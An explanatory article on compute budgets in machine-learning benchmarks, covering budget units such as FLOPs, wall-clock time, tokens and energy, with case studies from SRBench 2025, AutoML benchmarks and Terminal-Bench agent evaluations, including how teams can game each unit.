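# Fixed Compute Budgets and the Hardware Lottery in Machine-Learning Benchmarks

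## Why benchmarks limit time, memory and hardware

A benchmark is a standard test on which researchers compare systems. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) divide a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, which defines what to predict; a dataset with separate portions for training and evaluation; a metric that turns predictions into a score; and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A program learns from the training images and names the digit in each evaluation image, and its score is the share it gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so researchers regard MNIST as essentially solved.

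None of these four parts specifies how much computing a team may use. One team can train its MNIST entry for a minute on a laptop and another for a month on a thousand machines, and the leaderboard will show the same kind of number for both. That may be acceptable when a benchmark measures how well a finished model reads digits. But many benchmarks compare methods, the procedures that produce models, so that people can choose one for their own data. In such a comparison, the organiser usually runs every method afresh on the same datasets. How long each method runs and on what machine are then conditions of the experiment that somebody has to set. The compute budget is the amount of computing resource a method may use, in a stated unit such as hours. Tests of AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps with software tools, also need a budget, because an agent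 can nearly always make another attempt.

### The terms of a budget

A central processing unit (CPU) is a computer's general-purpose processor, and a modern one has several cores that can work in parallel. A graphics processing unit (GPU) began as a chip for video games and film graphics. According to Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, a CPU handles any set of complex instructions well, while a GPU is far better at carrying out many simple ones in parallel, such as the matrix multiplications central to neural networks. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Hooker uses the phrase "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

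Large comparisons run on a cluster, a group of networked computers. Each computer is a node, and a program called the scheduler assigns jobs to nodes.

Wall-clock time is the time between the start and end of a run, including any waiting. CPU time is the time that processor cores spend working on the run, summed over the cores. If ten cores each calculate for an hour, the job has used ten CPU-hours, according to bwHPC's *HPC Glossary*, a guide for users of university clusters in south-west Germany, even if only one hour of wall-clock time has passed. A program waiting for a file uses wall-clock time but almost no CPU time. Caltech HPC, however, uses "walltime" for the maximum runtime of a job, after which the system terminates it. A memory cap is the most working memory a run may occupy. A run that needs more will normally crash or be killed, however much time it has left.

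### Why organisers set a cap

More computing usually leads to a better score. A method that searches through candidate models can try more of them in ten hours than in one, so if each team uses as much computing as it likes, the ranking partly measures how much each team used.

The gain from a larger budget varies widely between benchmarks. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, gave language models far larger budgets than published tests usually allow. They measured the budgets in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge across many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens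 added 11.9 points. But the gain was only 0.3 points on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro, where they nearly doubled a budget of 16 million tokens, and on the medical test HealthBench, where they used some 600 times the usual budget.

The two large gains varied between models by almost as much as their averages, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. Each run also kept credit for its best submitted answer, so extra tokens could raise a score but never lower it. Still, a twelve-point difference is enough to reorder a leaderboard, and an organiser who has not measured how scores change with more tokens cannot know whether a new benchmark will behave like FrontierMath or like HealthBench.

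*AutoML Benchmark with shorter time constraints and early stopping* (Campero Jurado, Vanschoren and Gijsbers, 2025) tested automated machine learning (AutoML) systems, which choose and tune models without a human expert, with time limits of 5, 10, 30 and 60 minutes. The average rankings hardly changed, with correlations above 0.96 between any two limits. But every system had the same limit in each round, so the result doesn't justify comparing a system that ran for five minutes with one that ran for an hour.

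Benchmarks also cap resources because evaluation is expensive, which is the more mundane reason but perhaps the stronger one in practice. Campero Jurado and colleagues estimate that testing a single method on AMLB, the standard AutoML benchmark, takes about 40,000 CPU-hours. That covers 104 datasets with ten train-and-test splits each, with every split run on eight cores once for one hour and once for four hours. For AI agents, *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that running one agent once through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars, and that the most expensive model costs more than $2,200 on a version that includes images. Kapoor and Stroebl (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or a little under two dollars each.

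Comparing agents reliably often takes more than one run of each. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a model that predicts flight delays. Repeated runs of the same agent and language model differed more than the averages of the different pairings did. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Longer runs leave less money for repetition, so a cap on each run makes repetition affordable. They capped the Python programs an agent started at 18,000 CPU-seconds (five CPU-hours) per run, not counting the language model's own computing. They could therefore know before starting that the 312 runs of their main study would use at most about 1,560 CPU-hours of such work.

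Users also have limits. Campero Jurado and colleagues point to systems that must retrain their models frequently, where a method that needs four hours is useless however accurate it is. A benchmark with a similar limit gives those users a ranking they can act on. But a limit that organisers choose to save money may not match the conditions any user works under.

Standard hardware also makes experiments easier to repeat. *AMLB* (2022) describes experiments on a standard type of machine that anyone can rent from Amazon, with eight virtual cores and 32 GB of memory, so that other researchers can reproduce and extend the results without a private cluster, though they still have to pay for the computing time. Campero Jurado and colleagues list several studies that left out some of the benchmark's datasets because of the computing cost, which means that average scores from different papers no longer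 come from the same test.

### SRBench 2025 as an example

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits data. Ordinary regression adjusts the numbers in a formula of fixed shape, such as a straight line, while symbolic regression also searches for the shape. Many methods use genetic programming, which keeps a population of candidate formulas, alters and recombines them, and favours the ones that fit best. This search has no natural end, because it can always produce another generation of formulas.

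SRBench is the best-known benchmark for symbolic regression. *Call for Action* (Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues, 2025) updated it, nearly doubling the number of methods and replacing the limit on how many candidate formulas a method could evaluate with a time limit in hours.

| Setting | SRBench 2025 |
|---|---|
| Methods | 25, of which 21 run on CPUs and 4 on GPUs |
| Datasets | 24, in two groups of 12 |
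| Runs | 30 for each method on each dataset, with different random seeds |
| Memory | 10 GB per job |
| Processor | one core, no subprocesses; GPUs for methods that support them |
| Tuning | up to 6 hours |
| Final training | up to 1 hour |
| At the time limit | an alarm signal (SIGALRM) to terminate the process |

Each run first sets aside a quarter of the data for the final test. The benchmark software then tunes the method on the remaining three quarters by trying a list of combinations of settings, such as population size. It trains the method with each combination on two thirds of this training data and checks it on the other third, repeating this until each third has been used for checking. It keeps the combination with the best average fit, retrains the method on all the training data, and scores the resulting formula on the quarter it set aside. The time limit is the same for every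 dataset, although the smallest, with Kepler's planetary data, has 6 rows and the largest has 31,104.

Running 25 methods on 24 datasets with 30 repetitions each makes 18,000 runs. At a maximum of seven hours per run, the benchmark could take up to 126,000 hours, or a little over 14 years on a single core. In practice the maximum is 108,720 hours, because four of the methods used no tuning time. Bingo, Brush and GP-GOMEA were incompatible with the tuning software, and FFX has no settings to tune.

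Aldeia and colleagues report a far smaller total of 1 year, 43 weeks and 5 days on one core, or about 16,100 hours. The paper does not break this figure down, but it appears to cover final training and leave out tuning, because final training alone would take 18,000 hours if every run used its full hour. Some methods stop early, which is consistent with the total being slightly lower. A run's nominal budget is what the rules allow it, here one hour of final training, and its realised budget is what it uses.

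If the inference is right, a group planning to repeat the whole benchmark could need six or seven times the published figure. Either way, the original team needed more than that figure. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, reports that the entire benchmark ran twice because the first attempt failed to save some results. The thesis calls the total an estimate and notes that the measured time and energy exclude the computationally demanding pre-training that developers had already done for three methods built on transformers, a type of neural network.

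Aldeia and colleagues give two reasons for fixing time, memory and hardware. Nodes in a cluster can differ in speed and in how busy they are, which makes it hard to set one budget or test all methods under identical conditions. They also write that fixed resources can help mitigate the hardware lottery, though this claim is open to question.

The protocol gives every method the same memory, cores and hours, but not the same nodes, and a slow node does less computation in an hour than a fast one. Before the experiments, Aldeia worried that the scheduler might accidentally send some methods to better machines than others. The second execution offered a partial check, because the energy measurements from the two rounds agreed. That agreement is good evidence for the energy figures but weaker evidence for the accuracy scores, which could shift for particular methods without changing total energy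 much.

### Where the distortions come from

A time limit can change a ranking even on identical machines, because it stops methods at different stages of their progress. In the AutoML experiments, GAMA, which uses an evolutionary search, ranked on average 1.46 places worse at 5 minutes than at 60, although the overall ranking was stable. Campero Jurado and colleagues explain that an evolutionary method without time to evaluate its first population is in effect searching at random. In SRBench, by contrast, the neural method NeSymRes finishes long before the one-hour limit, and Aldeia and colleagues warn that such early finishes may skew the comparison.

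The machine used for a run can also affect a comparison. *Random Symbolic Boosting* (2026) compares a new symbolic regression method with published SRBench results. The new method ran on a workstation with 1.70 GHz processors, whereas the older results came from cluster nodes at 2.60 GHz. Both sides had a maximum number of evaluations, which partly protects the accuracy comparison from the hardware difference. It does not protect the comparison of training times, where the lower clock speed probably makes the new method look slower than it is. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka avoided this problem in their repeated-run studies by running every pairing of agent and model on every machine, so that a slow machine would affect all of them.

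Hardware fit, meaning how well a method's operations suit the processor and software it runs on, would still matter if every method had the same node and no time limit. SRBench gives GPUs to four neural methods and a single CPU core to the other 21. The amount of arithmetic a method can do in an hour differs considerably between the two groups, and Aldeia and colleagues list the fair comparison of GPU and CPU methods among the benchmark's unsolved difficulties. The one-core rule also affects fit. PySR, for instance, manages several populations of formulas in parallel and could use many cores.

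PySR also shows how hard it is to separate the causes of a bad score afterwards. It is the only SRBench method written in Julia, which compiles programs as they run, and Aldeia attributes its long training times to that. If such a method scores badly on a dataset, the one-hour limit may have been too short, the node may have been slow, or the single core and the compilation may have held it back. A longer limit would help in the first case, a rerun on other nodes would reveal the second, and more cores or a version compiled in advance would help in the third. Researchers cannot tell from the score alone which of these to try.

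## Choosing the unit of the budget

SRBench limits how many hours each method can run. Its organisers could instead have limited the number of formulas a method tries, the arithmetic it performs or the electricity it uses, and each choice would have suited different methods. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) examined this problem in detail for neural networks in *The Efficiency Misnomer*. They call any measure of the resources a model uses a "cost indicator", and they showed that two models can swap ranks when the indicator changes. A benchmark organiser can choose from roughly eight such indicators.

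| Unit | How to measure it | What it leaves out | What it favours | How a team can game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations or training steps | A counter in the program | The work inside each one | Methods that do a lot per evaluation | Pack more work into each one |
| Parameters | Count the numbers that training adjusts | How often the model uses each number | Models that reuse parameters | Reuse them more, or feed in longer inputs |
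| FLOPs | A formula or a profiling library | Memory traffic, and operations that must wait for each other | Sparse models and deep, narrow ones | Search for designs with few but slow operations |
| CPU time | The operating system's record | Waiting, GPUs and remote services | Methods that compute elsewhere | Move work to a GPU or a remote service |
| Wall-clock time | A clock | How many processors are busy | Parallel and well-engineered programs | Add processors, or tune for a fast start |
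| Energy | A power meter, or an estimate from processor activity | Waiting time, and often pre-training | Methods that draw little power | Start measuring after the expensive part |
| Tokens | The log of the model or its provider | The size of the model, and programs it runs | Large models | Use a larger model, or leave out repeated text |
| Money | Usage multiplied by price | Anything somebody else pays for | Whatever is cheap that month | Quote a discounted price |

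### Evaluations and training steps

In symbolic regression, an evaluation usually means testing one candidate formula against the data. The number of evaluations does not depend on the machine's speed, so *Random Symbolic Boosting* could stay within SRBench's old cap in 2026 on a much slower workstation.

The problem with counting evaluations is that some take much more compute than others. The method gplearn, a standard form of genetic programming, picks the numbers in its formulas at random, so testing a formula takes one pass through the data. Operon refines the numbers in each candidate with an iterative fitting procedure, which goes through the data repeatedly. If that takes ten passes, 1,000 evaluations in Operon take about as much compute as 10,000 in gplearn. FFX has no population of candidates. It builds a set of basic functions and combines them in a single regression, so it isn't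 obvious what an organiser would count as an evaluation.

Aldeia and colleagues write that the original budget was hard to measure uniformly across such different approaches, and Aldeia gives this as the reason for changing to wall-clock hours. A small, separate experiment in the thesis illustrates the problem. Versions of the program that simplified formulas took significantly longer on five of six datasets because they fitted the numbers in each formula a second time afterwards, and a count of formulas would not include that second fit.

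The field had already used time limits. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (2023) describes a 2022 SRBench competition that allowed one hour for datasets of up to 1,000 samples and ten hours for datasets of up to 10,000. Aldeia and colleagues report that a later comparison also used a time limit, partly to encourage efficient programming. A time limit changes what the benchmark measures because, unlike a cap on evaluations, it heavily penalizes a slow implementation of a good search strategy.

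The change to hours was also incomplete. Eight of the 25 methods in SRBench 2025 have no time-limit setting, so the organisers adjusted other settings until these methods stopped at roughly the right time. They also enlarged the search of methods that finished very quickly, for example by adding generations, and aimed for runs of 30 minutes to an hour. Some methods were therefore still limited by a number of generations, which the organisers chose to approximate the hour.

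Another of Aldeia's arguments against evaluation counts is that some of the fastest programs used a lot of energy. I find this argument weaker than it first appears.

 That observation counts at least as much against hours, because these programs were cheap in time and expensive in energy.

Neural networks have a similar unit, the training step, which is one update of the model's parameters. Dehghani and colleagues point out that some optimisers perform several internal updates within one reported step, so a team can include almost as many updates in a step as it likes.

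### Parameters and FLOPs

For an ordinary transformer, the design behind most language models, parameters and FLOPs rise together. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) uses the standard approximation that a model with N parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers, needs about 2N FLOPs to process a token and about 6N to train on one. The factor of 2 counts one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The approximation assumes that the model uses each parameter once per token, which is false for two families of models.

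A Universal Transformer shares parameters by passing its input through the same layer repeatedly. If that layer has 10 million parameters and runs 12 times, the model does as much arithmetic as one with 120 million parameters and no sharing. A Switch Transformer is sparse: some of its layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one of them. With 64 experts of 10 million parameters each, such a layer stores 640 million parameters but does little more arithmetic per token than a layer with 10 million.

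Dehghani and colleagues compared both designs with standard Transformers on 64 of Google's TPU chips. Measured against parameter count, the Universal Transformer did well and the Switch Transformer did badly, always losing to a standard model with the same number of parameters. The order reversed when they measured quality against FLOPs or throughput (examples processed per second). The Switch Transformer offered high quality for the compute it used because its idle experts no longer counted against it, while the Universal Transformer fell behind because every pass through its shared layer counted.

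Work from 2026 on models that reuse layers, now also called looped models, confirms that the unit matters but complicates the result. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, models that run their middle layers two, four or eight times hold about 61%, 41% and 31% of the parameters of a standard model that has the same width and executes the same number of layers. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) finds that looping improves quality for little extra storage, but separate layers generally give better quality for the same training FLOPs.

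That second finding does not always hold. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports a comparison on mathematical reasoning in which every model executed 24 layers. Relative to a model with 24 distinct layers, models with 12, 8, 6 and 4 distinct layers scored +5.0, −0.9, +0.5 and −4.5 percentage points, so only the heaviest sharing clearly hurt performance. When training data is limited, a model that shares layers can outperform one that doesn't. In *Loop Before You Leap* (2026), a looped model with 97 million parameters scored 76.2% on BLiMP, a test of grammar, against 70.8% for a 48-layer standard model with the same inference compute. The deeper standard models fitted their training data better but did worse on the test, which looks like overfitting.

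Parameter counts can be a poor guide to compute even within one design. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes each patch as a token. Dehghani and colleagues list a version with patches of 64 by 64 pixels that has 95.3 million parameters and needs 0.93 billion FLOPs per image. The version with patches of 8 by 8 pixels has fewer parameters, 86.5 million, but needs 78.5 billion FLOPs, 84 times as many.

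Matching two models on one of these units can also handicap one of them. ByT5, a language model that reads individual bytes, doesn't need the large table that stores a vocabulary of word fragments. The rest of its network was enlarged to make up the missing parameters, which made the model much slower because the table had required almost no computation. Perceiver IO, another neural network, matched FLOPs instead, which meant shrinking the rival model, BERT, to 20 million parameters and 6 layers, against 425 million parameters and 40 layers for Perceiver IO.

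### FLOPs and time

FLOPs are appealing because anyone can calculate them without owning the hardware. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) gives a formula for estimating the FLOPs of language models that sort search results, and its estimates follow the measured counts closely. The paper calls FLOPs a steadier measure than response time or token counts, but adds that they don't account for memory bandwidth, energy use or system load.

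Another experiment by Dehghani and colleagues shows how much the choice of unit matters. A vision transformer with 48 narrow layers and one with 12 wide layers both need about 4.4 billion FLOPs per image. The deep model reaches 61.8% accuracy on the ImageNet image collection and the wide one 58.3%, so the deep model wins under a FLOPs budget. But it takes 0.64 milliseconds per image, against 0.35 for the wide model, because layers have to run one after another while the operations inside a wide layer can run in parallel. The wide model wins under a budget of 0.35 milliseconds, since the deepest narrow model they tested that still fits has 24 layers and reaches only 55.7%.

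Moving data also takes time that FLOP counts do not include. *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures* (2026) cites a measurement in which the image network ConvNeXt-T trained at about 60% of the speed of the older ResNet-50, despite similar FLOPs, because of the time spent on memory access. *Time Matters* (2024) found that the estimated number of memory copies predicted a language model's final training result better than FLOP-based approaches did.

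A team that optimises for FLOPs may end up with a slow model. EfficientNet, a family of image networks, came from an automated search for networks with few FLOPs. Its accuracy is excellent for its FLOP count, but it runs more slowly than two rival families with a similar count.

Wall-clock time avoids these errors because it includes everything a user waits for. It also depends on the quality of the code and the speed of the machine, so a result in seconds is hard to interpret without knowing both. Speed can mean either throughput or latency, the time before any answer arrives. A system that processes a batch of 100 images in one second has a throughput of 100 images per second and a latency of one second. Larger batches can increase throughput while making latency worse.

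Teams can game training time more subtly. Settings that make a model learn quickly at first often lower its final accuracy, so a team can tune for accuracy at the deadline instead. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, measures how long a fixed model takes to reach a fixed quality. Dehghani and colleagues accept that this holds many things constant, but warn against drawing broad conclusions from it, because a method that reaches the target twice as fast as its rival may reach a slightly higher target later than the rival, or never.

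CPU time excludes waiting, so it varies less than wall-clock time on a cluster where runs wait for a shared disk. It still varies with processor speed, and it misses work done off the CPU. In SRBench, the one-core rule keeps CPU time and wall-clock time close for most methods, but a CPU-time budget would miss much of the work of the four GPU methods. It would miss even more of an AI agent's work, since the language model usually runs on somebody else's GPUs.

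### One large model or many small ones

Code generation is well suited to comparing units, because a small model can use the same budget as a large one by making more attempts. *The Larger the Better?* (Hassid, Remez and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with Code Llama, a family of programming models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters.

They started from a standard measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. To estimate it, they generated n attempts per problem, counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

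1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are wrong. The budgeted versions let the budget determine k:

- The pass rate under a FLOPs budget f is pass@k for the largest k whose attempts together need at most f FLOPs.
- The pass rate under a time budget t is pass@k for the largest k whose attempts together take at most t seconds.

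Suppose the budget is one attempt by the 70-billion-parameter model. That attempt uses 10.41 times as many FLOPs as an attempt by the 7-billion-parameter model, but takes 14.19 times as long on the same eight GPUs. The small model therefore gets 10 attempts if the budget is measured in FLOPs and 14 if it is measured in time. On the 3,000 interview-level problems of APPS, a collection of programming exercises, this difference is enough to change which model wins.

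| | FLOPs budget | Time budget |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by the 7-billion model | 10 | 14 |
| Its pass rate | 4.4–5.3% | 5.5–5.8% |
| Pass rate of one attempt by the 70-billion model | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Winner | 70 billion | 7 billion, narrowly |

The ranges are interpolated from the pass rates that Hassid and colleagues give for 4, 16 and 32 attempts, which are 2.7%, 6.1% and 8.3%. Because each additional attempt helps less than the one before, these rates bound the values in between. The small model's lead under the time budget is at most about 0.3 points, or roughly nine problems, so it shows that a ranking can depend on the unit but is weak evidence about which model is better. On HumanEval, an easier test, the unit does not change the ranking, because four attempts by the small model (48.9%) already beat one by the large model (46.7%).

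The large model probably loses more under the time budget because it uses the hardware less efficiently. Unlike the 13-billion-parameter model, it does not fit on one of the experiment's GPUs. The comparison also assumes that tests are available to pick out the correct attempt. When Hassid and colleagues had a language model choose among the small model's attempts without tests, the result was worse than a single answer from a larger model.

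Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, revise the case for small models by changing the unit again. While a language model writes, it keeps a cache of intermediate results for all the earlier text and reads it back for each new token. They add this traffic to the arithmetic:

equivalent FLOPs = FLOPs + memory accesses × I

The factor I is the amount of arithmetic a processor can do in the time of one memory access. Small models have large caches for their size. Qwen3-0.6B has 1.2 GB of parameters but needs a 3.5 GB cache for 32,000 tokens. A model in the same family with over 50 times as many parameters needs only an 8 GB cache.

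Many attempts by small models seemed the most efficient way to reach high accuracy on competition mathematics when compute was measured in plain FLOPs, but a 14-billion-parameter model with fewer attempts did better under equivalent FLOPs. The two studies don't contradict each other, since Hassid and colleagues limited answers to 256 or 512 tokens and the amount of data read from the cache grows with the square of the answer's length. Sadhukhan and colleagues add that mixture-of-experts models do less arithmetic on their parameters but don't read less from the cache, so a sparse model's advantage in FLOPs is a weaker guide to the resources it needs when answers are long.

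### Energy and money

Energy is average power multiplied by time, so a fast program can use more energy than a slow one. Aldeia found this in SRBench even though each method had only one core, and suggested that the fast programs used the processor or memory more intensively. The figures came from eco2AI, a program that estimates energy use from processor and memory activity and is cheaper but less exact than a power meter.

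FLOPs are a poor substitute for measuring energy across different designs. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) describes an earlier study of image classifiers that found a significant correlation between FLOPs and energy within one architecture but little between architectures. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) found models for programming tasks that had similar FLOPs but vastly different energy use, though the two correlated on one task, predicting vulnerabilities. Parameter count is an even worse substitute. In *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning* (2026), changing how far a network's filter moves at each step reduced energy use without changing the parameter count.

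An energy budget must also specify where measurement starts. Suppose one model takes 1,000 kWh to train and 0.002 kWh per query, and another takes 100 kWh to train and 0.005 kWh per query. The second uses less total energy up to 300,000 queries, and the first uses less after that. If a benchmark measures only training or only queries, its ranking won't reflect this dependence on the number of queries. Leaving out pre-training, as SRBench's energy figures do for three methods, has the same effect.

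A budget set in money raises the same question of what to include, and it also depends on prices. Training cost is usually estimated as the running time multiplied by the number of chips and the rental price of each. Money is the only unit that combines processors, memory and electricity in a single figure that a buyer pays. But a provider can halve its price overnight, which can change the ranking even though the methods are the same.

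### Tokens and AI agents

Tokens are a convenient budget unit for AI agents because providers already count them for billing, but they are a crude measure of computation. A token from the largest Code Llama takes about ten times as much computation as one from the smallest, by the FLOPs figures above, so a cap on tokens favours large models. An agent can also save tokens by writing a program that searches for hours, because the cap doesn't count the program's computation.

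The token count depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a language model its tools, manages what it reads and decides when it stops. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two language models in three scaffolds (which they call harnesses) on 50 command-line tasks, with a limit of 15 minutes per attempt. They calculated tokens per solved task by dividing all tokens used, including those from failed attempts, by the number of tasks solved.

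| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

With either model, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, while pass rates differed by at most 8 points. OpenCode took only slightly more turns, so the gap comes from using more tokens per turn.

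Some of that gap may come from how tokens are counted. The totals for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK include cached tokens, which are earlier text that the provider has stored and need not process again. Goose reports a single total with no breakdown. Its figures work out at roughly 750 tokens per turn with Qwen, which seems too low for an agent that sends its instructions and history to the model at every turn. Vats and Golev say that differences in token accounting might contribute to the gap, but they also argue that the 40-fold ratio is robust because it rests on totals. That follows only if the totals count the same things. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, whose totals do count the same things, differ by less than a factor of two.

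A larger test later in 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), found differences of that smaller size. It ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, with pass rates of 96.0% and 97.5%. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three. So a twofold difference between scaffolds is well supported, but a fortyfold one needs a check that every scaffold counts tokens the same way.

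### Matching the unit to the question

A workable rule is to budget in the resource that the person using the result will run out of first. Someone waiting for an answer runs out of wall-clock time first, so the benchmark should measure that time on the kind of machine they have. Someone putting a model on a phone runs out of memory first, which makes parameter count relevant, though peak memory use is a better measure. The unit is CPU time for a research group with an allocation of CPU-hours, and money for a company choosing between agents built on different language models.

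Researchers who want to know which idea is better, regardless of how fast it runs on today's hardware, need a unit that does not depend on the machine. The number of evaluations works if every method does the same work in each evaluation, for example when two search strategies share the same fitting code. FLOPs work for variants of one architecture, and tokens work for scaffolds that use the same language model and the same token counter. In other cases, an organiser can score the same runs in a second unit and check whether the ranking stays the same.

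By this rule, a budget in hours suits SRBench if its readers want to know which program to run on their own data. It is less suitable if they want to know which search strategy finds good formulas with the fewest attempts, because a good strategy can score poorly when the program that implements it is slow.

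## Setting the size of the time and memory limits

After choosing hours or tokens as the unit, an organiser still has to decide how many to allow. The limit can determine which method wins when one improves quickly at first and another keeps improving for longer. Suppose method A solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks within 5 minutes and gains 2 percentage points each time the limit doubles, while method B solves 42% within 5 minutes and gains 8 points per doubling.

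| Time limit | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 60% | 42% | A |
| 10 minutes | 62% | 50% | A |
| 20 minutes | 64% | 58% | A |
| 40 minutes | 66% | 66% | Tie |
| 80 minutes | 68% | 74% | B |
| 160 minutes | 70% | 82% | B |

The two score curves cross at 40 minutes. With a 20-minute limit, A leads by six points, and with an 80-minute limit, B leads by six. Memory limits can have a more abrupt effect, because a method that needs 6 GB fails completely with a 4 GB limit and runs normally with 8 GB.

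The time limit can change which of two systems ranks higher in real benchmarks too. In the AutoML experiments of Campero Jurado and colleagues, GAMA had a better average rank at 60 minutes than TPOT, another evolutionary system (7.85 against 9.05), but TPOT was ahead at 30, 10 and 5 minutes. Crashes probably explain some of GAMA's deficit at 5 minutes, since a crashed run received the score of a trivial baseline. GAMA and TPOT were at the bottom of the ranking, the rest of which changed little, and AutoGluon came first at every time limit.

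McFadyen and colleagues found a larger reversal when they compared spending the same number of tokens on one long attempt at a task and on ten attempts with a tenth of the tokens each. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten short attempts overtook the long one at about 219,000 tokens, and at 5 million tokens they solved 60.6% of tasks, compared with 41.7% for the long one. On SWE-Bench Pro, they overtook it somewhere between 23 and 30 million tokens, well above the highest budget in published evaluations, which is about 16 million. One long attempt would therefore score higher in a test at the usual budget, while ten short ones would score slightly higher at 30 million tokens (70.1% to 67.3%).

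### Stopping runaway runs or rewarding efficiency

The right size for a limit depends on its purpose. Some limits only stop runs that have got stuck, such as when an agent is waiting for a program that will never finish. These limits should almost never stop a run that would have succeeded. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how much agents can speed up existing programs, gives each run eight hours but times only the finished program, so agents aren't penalized for working longer within that limit.

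Other limits are meant to reward efficiency, so they have to stop some runs or force methods to use fewer resources. This is a fair test only if the methods are given the limit. *AMLB* passes its time limit to each AutoML system, and AutoGluon responds by ending some training early or skipping some models. Terminal-Bench 3.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents, tells the agent how long it has. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, modified two coding agents so that they could see how many tokens they had left.

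A time limit rewards efficiency only crudely, because a method that finishes in one minute gets the same credit as one that finishes just before the deadline. An organiser who cares about speed can score it directly. *cua-speedrun* (2026) does this for agents that operate a desktop computer. It counts only the time an agent spends on the task, not the time needed to prepare the task, start the agent and check the result.

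In September 2025, a company called OpenBlock Labs misread the purpose of Terminal-Bench's time limits. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the company submitted what looked like the best score so far, but had given its agent a flat 30 minutes per task. Most tasks had a 5-minute limit. The change lengthened 75 limits, left 2 as they were and shortened 3. The organisers withdrew the score because extra time makes a task easier. The company then repeated the test under the official limits, and its agent came first again. Only this second test could show that the agent had not needed the longer limits to lead.

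### Anthropic's experiment with headroom

The most detailed evidence on the size of resource limits for agents comes from a 2026 experiment by the AI company Anthropic, described in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. The experiment used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that Merrill and Shaw's *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (2025) presents as a harder, better-verified successor to the first version.

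Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs on a machine it may share with other containers. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for every task, but clusters can enforce that recommendation differently. Container software uses a guaranteed allocation, which is the amount the system reserves for a run in advance, and a hard limit, which is the level of use at which the system stops the run. The gap between them is called the headroom.

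Suppose a task's recommended memory is 4 GB. If the reserved memory and the hard limit are both 4 GB, the system stops a run that briefly needs 4.5 GB. If the hard limit is 12 GB instead, the run still has 4 GB reserved but can use up to 8 GB more when the machine has memory to spare.

Anthropic originally set both numbers to the recommended amount. As many as 6% of tasks then failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task, and the scores did not match the official leaderboard. The leaderboard used a different service, which let containers briefly exceed their allocation.

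To measure the effect, the company ran the benchmark at six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amount (1×) to no limit. It used the same Claude model, tasks and harness (the software that starts, limits and scores the runs) at every setting. It published figures for three of the settings.

| Hard limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with 1× |
|---|---|---|
| 1× the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
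| 3× | 2.1% | Slightly higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Here p is the chance of a difference at least this large if the limit had no effect. The error rate fell at every step. Raising the limit from 1× to 3× prevented nearly two-thirds of the errors but did not significantly change the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. In those runs, the agent hit the limit while trying an approach that was not leading to a solution.

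The pattern changed above 3×, where errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every prevented error had become a solved task, more than 2 points of that gain must have come from runs that ended normally at 3× but without a correct solution. Anthropic attributes the gain to approaches that work only with generous resources, such as installing large software packages, starting expensive subprocesses or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

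The task bn-fit-modify, for example, requires fitting a Bayesian network (a model of how variables depend on each other). Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. This works with generous limits, but with tight ones the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any solution code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch using only Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. Both approaches are valid, so the memory limit determines which models can succeed with their usual approach.

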